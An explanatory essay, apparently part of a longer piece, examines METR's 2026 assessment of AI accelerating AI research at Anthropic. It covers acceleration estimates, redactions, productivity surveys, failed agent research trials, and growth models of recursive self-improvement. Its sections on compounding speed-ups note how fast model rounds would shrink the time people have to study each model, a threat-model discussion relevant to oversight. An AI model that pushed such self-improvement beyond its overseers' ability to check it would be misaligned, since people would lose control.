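Davidson and Reed disagree about what will happen once AI systems can do most AI research. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outsiders from METR investigate the narrower question of whether AI already speeds up that research. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI models can do.

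### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covers work from 12 August to 29 October. METR's researchers saw test scores for unreleased Anthropic models, along with figures on the company's computing power, staffing, code output and spending on running AI agents. They also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the researchers could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that the company withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

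METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic had put the figure at 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at released models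 could conclude that Anthropic's Mythos model was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

METR is confident that computing power doesn't explain the change. The amount Anthropic used for training kept growing, but no faster than before. METR roughly estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is now progressing at 1.9 times its old rate, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the rate would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

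Nobody can check the 80% figure against a second Anthropic that works without AI. Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with AI doing research. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, fitted several kinds of curve to past results on four measures of AI capability and tested which curve best predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. People could have invented these models without help from AI.

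### How solid is the factor of two?

The confidence interval covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. METR's researchers disagreed among themselves. Most of those on the project settled on about 2, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true value were nearer 1.3 or 3.

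The drop to 1.4 could have several explanations. METR presumably had no unreleased models from the other companies, so their most recent progress would be missing. Or Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which would raise its own growth rate without the whole field moving any faster. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical earlier rate would have been 25% higher, the same growth over the past year would give a ratio of about 1.5 instead of 1.9.

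The index also covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, and METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". Developers can use a verifier to train models on such tasks, so performance on them may improve faster than the ability to decide what is worth trying. Models might also get better at benchmark-style problems without becoming equally useful for research. METR also lists reasons the estimate could be too low: some growth rates have risen again recently, people are handing more research tasks to AI, and the index has sometimes understated what a new model could do in practice.

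Readers can't settle these questions from the published evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. In return for giving METR access, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it says they do. The version it submitted ran to about 100 pages. METR says much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

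Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free access to models. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Investors may welcome news that a company is moving twice as fast, but regulators may not, so it is hard to say whether Anthropic's interests would favor a higher or lower number.

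There is some evidence that Anthropic's public risk report in August made the speed-up from AI seem smaller than the company's private estimate. The report described a significant speed-up, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read and which gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so a reader who took "not yet" to mean "well short of" would have been misled.

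METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Eight times the code, twelve times the output?

Anthropic's own figures are much larger, and the company is the only source for them. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity, not quality. The Decoder describes a March survey of 130 Anthropic employees in which the median respondent thought the Mythos Preview model had quadrupled their output.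 Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

By October the estimates had grown again. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees with access to the best internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

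The polls and the factor of two could still both be right. Suppose AI makes 55 of every 100 hours of work go 12 times as fast and doesn't change the other 45. The 55 hours shrink to about 4.6, so the total falls to just under 50. The company then works about twice as fast, but an employee who thinks only about the tasks she gives to AI will notice a twelvefold speedup.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if a line of code is as useful as it used to be, the eightfold increase in code implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). Every standard economic model he tried gave this result. For example, if research output grows with the square root of the amount of code, and researchers do the same amount of everything else, then eight times the code produces √8, or about 2.8, times the research. But AI-written code may be longer than necessary,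 or go into experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and he notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post written before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives a lower estimate of the speed-up in research engineering: about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later, at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Engineering is only part of research, so the effect on overall progress would have been smaller. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's result surprised several careful people, including some at METR.

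Surveys outside Anthropic also report more modest gains. In one by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

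Self-reports are no better as evidence that AI isn't helping. In its February risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to support the claim that its Opus 4.6 model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the claim because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a whole field.

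Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, its estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by the middle of 2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

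The start and end figures alone fit very different forecasts. If Claude's share keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches about half in February 2027 and 100% a year later. If instead the odds keep multiplying by the same factor every six months (1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 26% is odds of about 1 to 3), the share reaches 92% by February 2027. The last few per cent could take longer than all the rest, since people tend to hand over the easiest work first.

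### Doing the engineering and doing the research

Anthropic's staff told METR that the speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people, not from AI doing research by itself, though METR saw some signs that independent contributions would soon matter more. McCandlish similarly took METR's findings to mean that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

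In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested how agents do when people leave the research to them. They took research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The answers had not yet been published, so the agents couldn't have seen them in training. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the two papers judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

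This fits METR's account quite well. If agents can write and run experiments but can't yet produce a study that an expert in the subject would accept, they will be most useful to someone who can tell which experiments to run and what the results mean. They will help that person get through far more work, but won't get very far on their own. We would also expect this pattern if judging research questions is harder to train than writing code, because there is mostly no test for good judgement as there is for working code.

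However, the study used only two questions, and agents that succeed three times out of four would still fail both about 6% of the time. The original authors were also demanding judges, because they knew their subject better than almost anyone and had their own idea of a good answer. The study shows that these agents can fail at research after succeeding at the engineering, but not how often they do. Better models were also available by the time METR finished at Anthropic.

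METR has since looked at public models as well. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". This makes it harder to tell whether progress is speeding up, because once nearly every new model passes a test, the test can't show how much better the next one is.

### When a speed-up compounds

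A company that goes twice as fast has not thereby started an intelligence explosion. It depends on whether the faster progress leads to still faster progress, and a simple equation shows the difference. Let A stand for how good AI systems are at AI research, and suppose that

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = cA^r$$

The left side is the rate at which A grows. The number c sets the overall pace, and r determines how much the pace depends on the ability already reached.

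When A doubles, it grows $2^r$ times as fast. But the next doubling also requires twice as much improvement (from 2 to 4 rather than from 1 to 2), so it takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. This factor is about 0.71 if r is 1.5, so the doublings get shorter, and about 1.41 if r is 0.5, so they get longer. The table gives the doubling times in months if the first takes a year.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Afterwards |
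|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | ever shorter |
| r = 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | always 12 |
| r = 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | ever longer |
| r = 0.5, but c doubles after the first doubling | 12 | 8.5 | 12 | 17, then ever longer |

With r = 1.5, all the doublings together take a finite time:

$$12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + \dots = \frac{12}{1 - 0.707} \approx 41 \text{ months}$$

A grows without limit as month 41 approaches. With r = 1, growth is exponential. Even with r = 0.5, growth speeds up, with A gaining one unit in the first 12 months and two in the next 17. So a claim that progress is "accelerating" may mean only that each month brings more than the last, which is true in every row and needn't lead to an explosion.

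The last row gives a reason for caution about METR's result. If something doubles c once, such as a better training method or a large intake of new staff, the first two doublings take 12 and 8.5 months, exactly as they do with r = 1.5. For more than a year and a half, nobody could tell from the timing alone whether this was the start of an explosion or a one-time speedup that would wear off.

METR's finding that AI is behind most of the acceleration makes a compounding speed-up more likely, but doesn't establish one. AI could also speed up research just once, if it makes experiments faster to run while people still have to choose and interpret them. For the speed-up to compound, each new generation of models has to make research faster again, by enough to offset the increasing difficulty of the problems.

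### Why the curve can't become vertical

Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's future, pointed out in August 2026 that the vertical limit disappears if each trip around the loop takes a fixed time. The equation assumes that any improvement in A speeds up research at once. In practice, a company has to design, train, test and deploy a model before it can help develop the next one.

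Suppose each round takes at least three months, however good the AI is. Then only 13 rounds can finish in the first 41 months. Each round improves the model by a finite amount, so the total improvement is also finite. The same is true if the minimum is a week or an hour. Chalmers's series of ever faster doublings within four years also needs each round to take half as long as the last, with no lower limit.

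Ord's point still allows each of the 13 models to improve on its predecessor by a larger percentage than the one before did. If the first were 10% better, the next 20% and the next 40%, ability would grow faster than exponentially, although the curve would never become vertical. The length of each round matters more than whether the curve becomes vertical. With six-month rounds, people would have only six or seven models to deal with before month 41, and half a year to study each one. With one-week rounds, they would have about 178 models and only a week for each.

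### Is the loop strong enough?

The value of r depends on two opposing effects. Better AI speeds up research, but the easy discoveries get used up. Suppose a 1% increase in A raises research output by 0.8% but makes each further percentage gain 0.3% harder to achieve. The percentage growth rate of A then rises by about 0.5%, and r is 1.5. If we swap the two numbers, r is 0.5.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) weighs these two effects against each other in a "recursive reproduction number", similar to the number epidemiologists use for how many new cases each case of a disease causes. When the number is above 1, the effects of a small improvement grow from one generation of AI systems to the next, and when it is below 1, they die away. In this model, the number could pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress could be very rapid while it is still below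 1, which makes current evidence harder to interpret.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make a first attempt at putting numbers into such a model. They describe AI progress as a network of feedback loops. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%, and the strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. If 1% better AI led to 0.5% more research, and 1% more research led to 0.4% better AI, the loop's strength would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. An initial improvement of 1% would then bring another 0.2%, then 0.04%, and so on, for a total of 1.25%. If the product were 1 or more, the process would keep going without further help, much like Turing's supercritical pile.

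Cunningham and colleagues find, on a rough calculation, that the loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration by themselves, though they seem to be getting stronger. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) concludes more definitely that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak. If he is right, the loop's value, measured by the same kind of product, is between 0.1 and 0.2, so every 1% of improvement ends up as 1.11% to 1.25%. AI would then be a useful research tool that adds somewhat to its own progress.

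Both estimates date from September 2026, before METR's study. Its results should make us less confident in them, but to work out the strength of the feedback loop from a speed-up, we would also need to know how much better AI systems became at research, and nobody does. On METR's rough figures, Anthropic progresses at 1.9 times its old rate with AI and would manage about 1.2 times without it, so AI makes progress about 1.6 times as fast. If AI systems' research ability doubled over the year, the link from better AI to faster progress is strong, with an elasticity of about 0.7. If they became ten times as good, the elasticity is only about 0.2. We can't use an index of benchmark scores to decide which is closer to the truth, because it has no natural unit of research ability.

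Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI systems might keep getting better at raising scores on AI research benchmarks without getting much better at other valuable work. Such a narrow feedback loop could still be strong, but the abilities it improved would matter mainly to AI companies. METR's measure can't rule this out because it covers well-specified tasks.

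METR looked for obstacles and found no evidence that algorithms, data or computing power, whether for training or for experiments, would significantly hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this because its view of the obstacles changed several times as it got more information. Anthropic also redacted the analysis. A year is short compared with the many rounds over which Thorstad expects diminishing returns to add up. The know-how that Reed worries about, which exists only in people's heads, is also easy to overlook while those people still work there.

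Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that a bottleneck might appear. The weakest part of the extrapolation is probably the step from AI that helps people to AI that works without them. A curve of how much faster people work with AI doesn't show when the people will become unnecessary. METR has found what Ball calls weak recursion, though the effect is stronger than most people expected.

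### A speed-up is not a sign of learning

METR measured how fast models improved, which required no theory of how they work. From the 1950s onwards, compilers, which translate code into instructions a processor can carry out, made programmers many times faster, and programmers used them to write better compilers. Nobody thinks a compiler has the concept of a loop as a programmer does. So even when a tool speeds up its own improvement, that isn't evidence that it learns as people do.

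METR's finding is evidence against the view that AI has to learn as people do before it can speed up AI research. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, and Anthropic and other developers generally keep a model's parameters fixed after release. If METR is roughly right, such models have sped up research a lot anyway. Someone who thinks these models only match patterns can still accept the finding, but calling them pattern matchers doesn't show that it must be false.

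Human-like learning might still matter for the work that people at Anthropic still do. They choose what to try and recognise when a result is interesting, and they get better at both through years of mistakes. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed at some part of this work. They could have lacked concepts that a researcher has, been unable to build up experience from one project to the next, or had too little training on this kind of research. Ordinary training may close the gap if the last explanation is right, but if either of the others is, AI could go on making researchers faster for years without replacing them.
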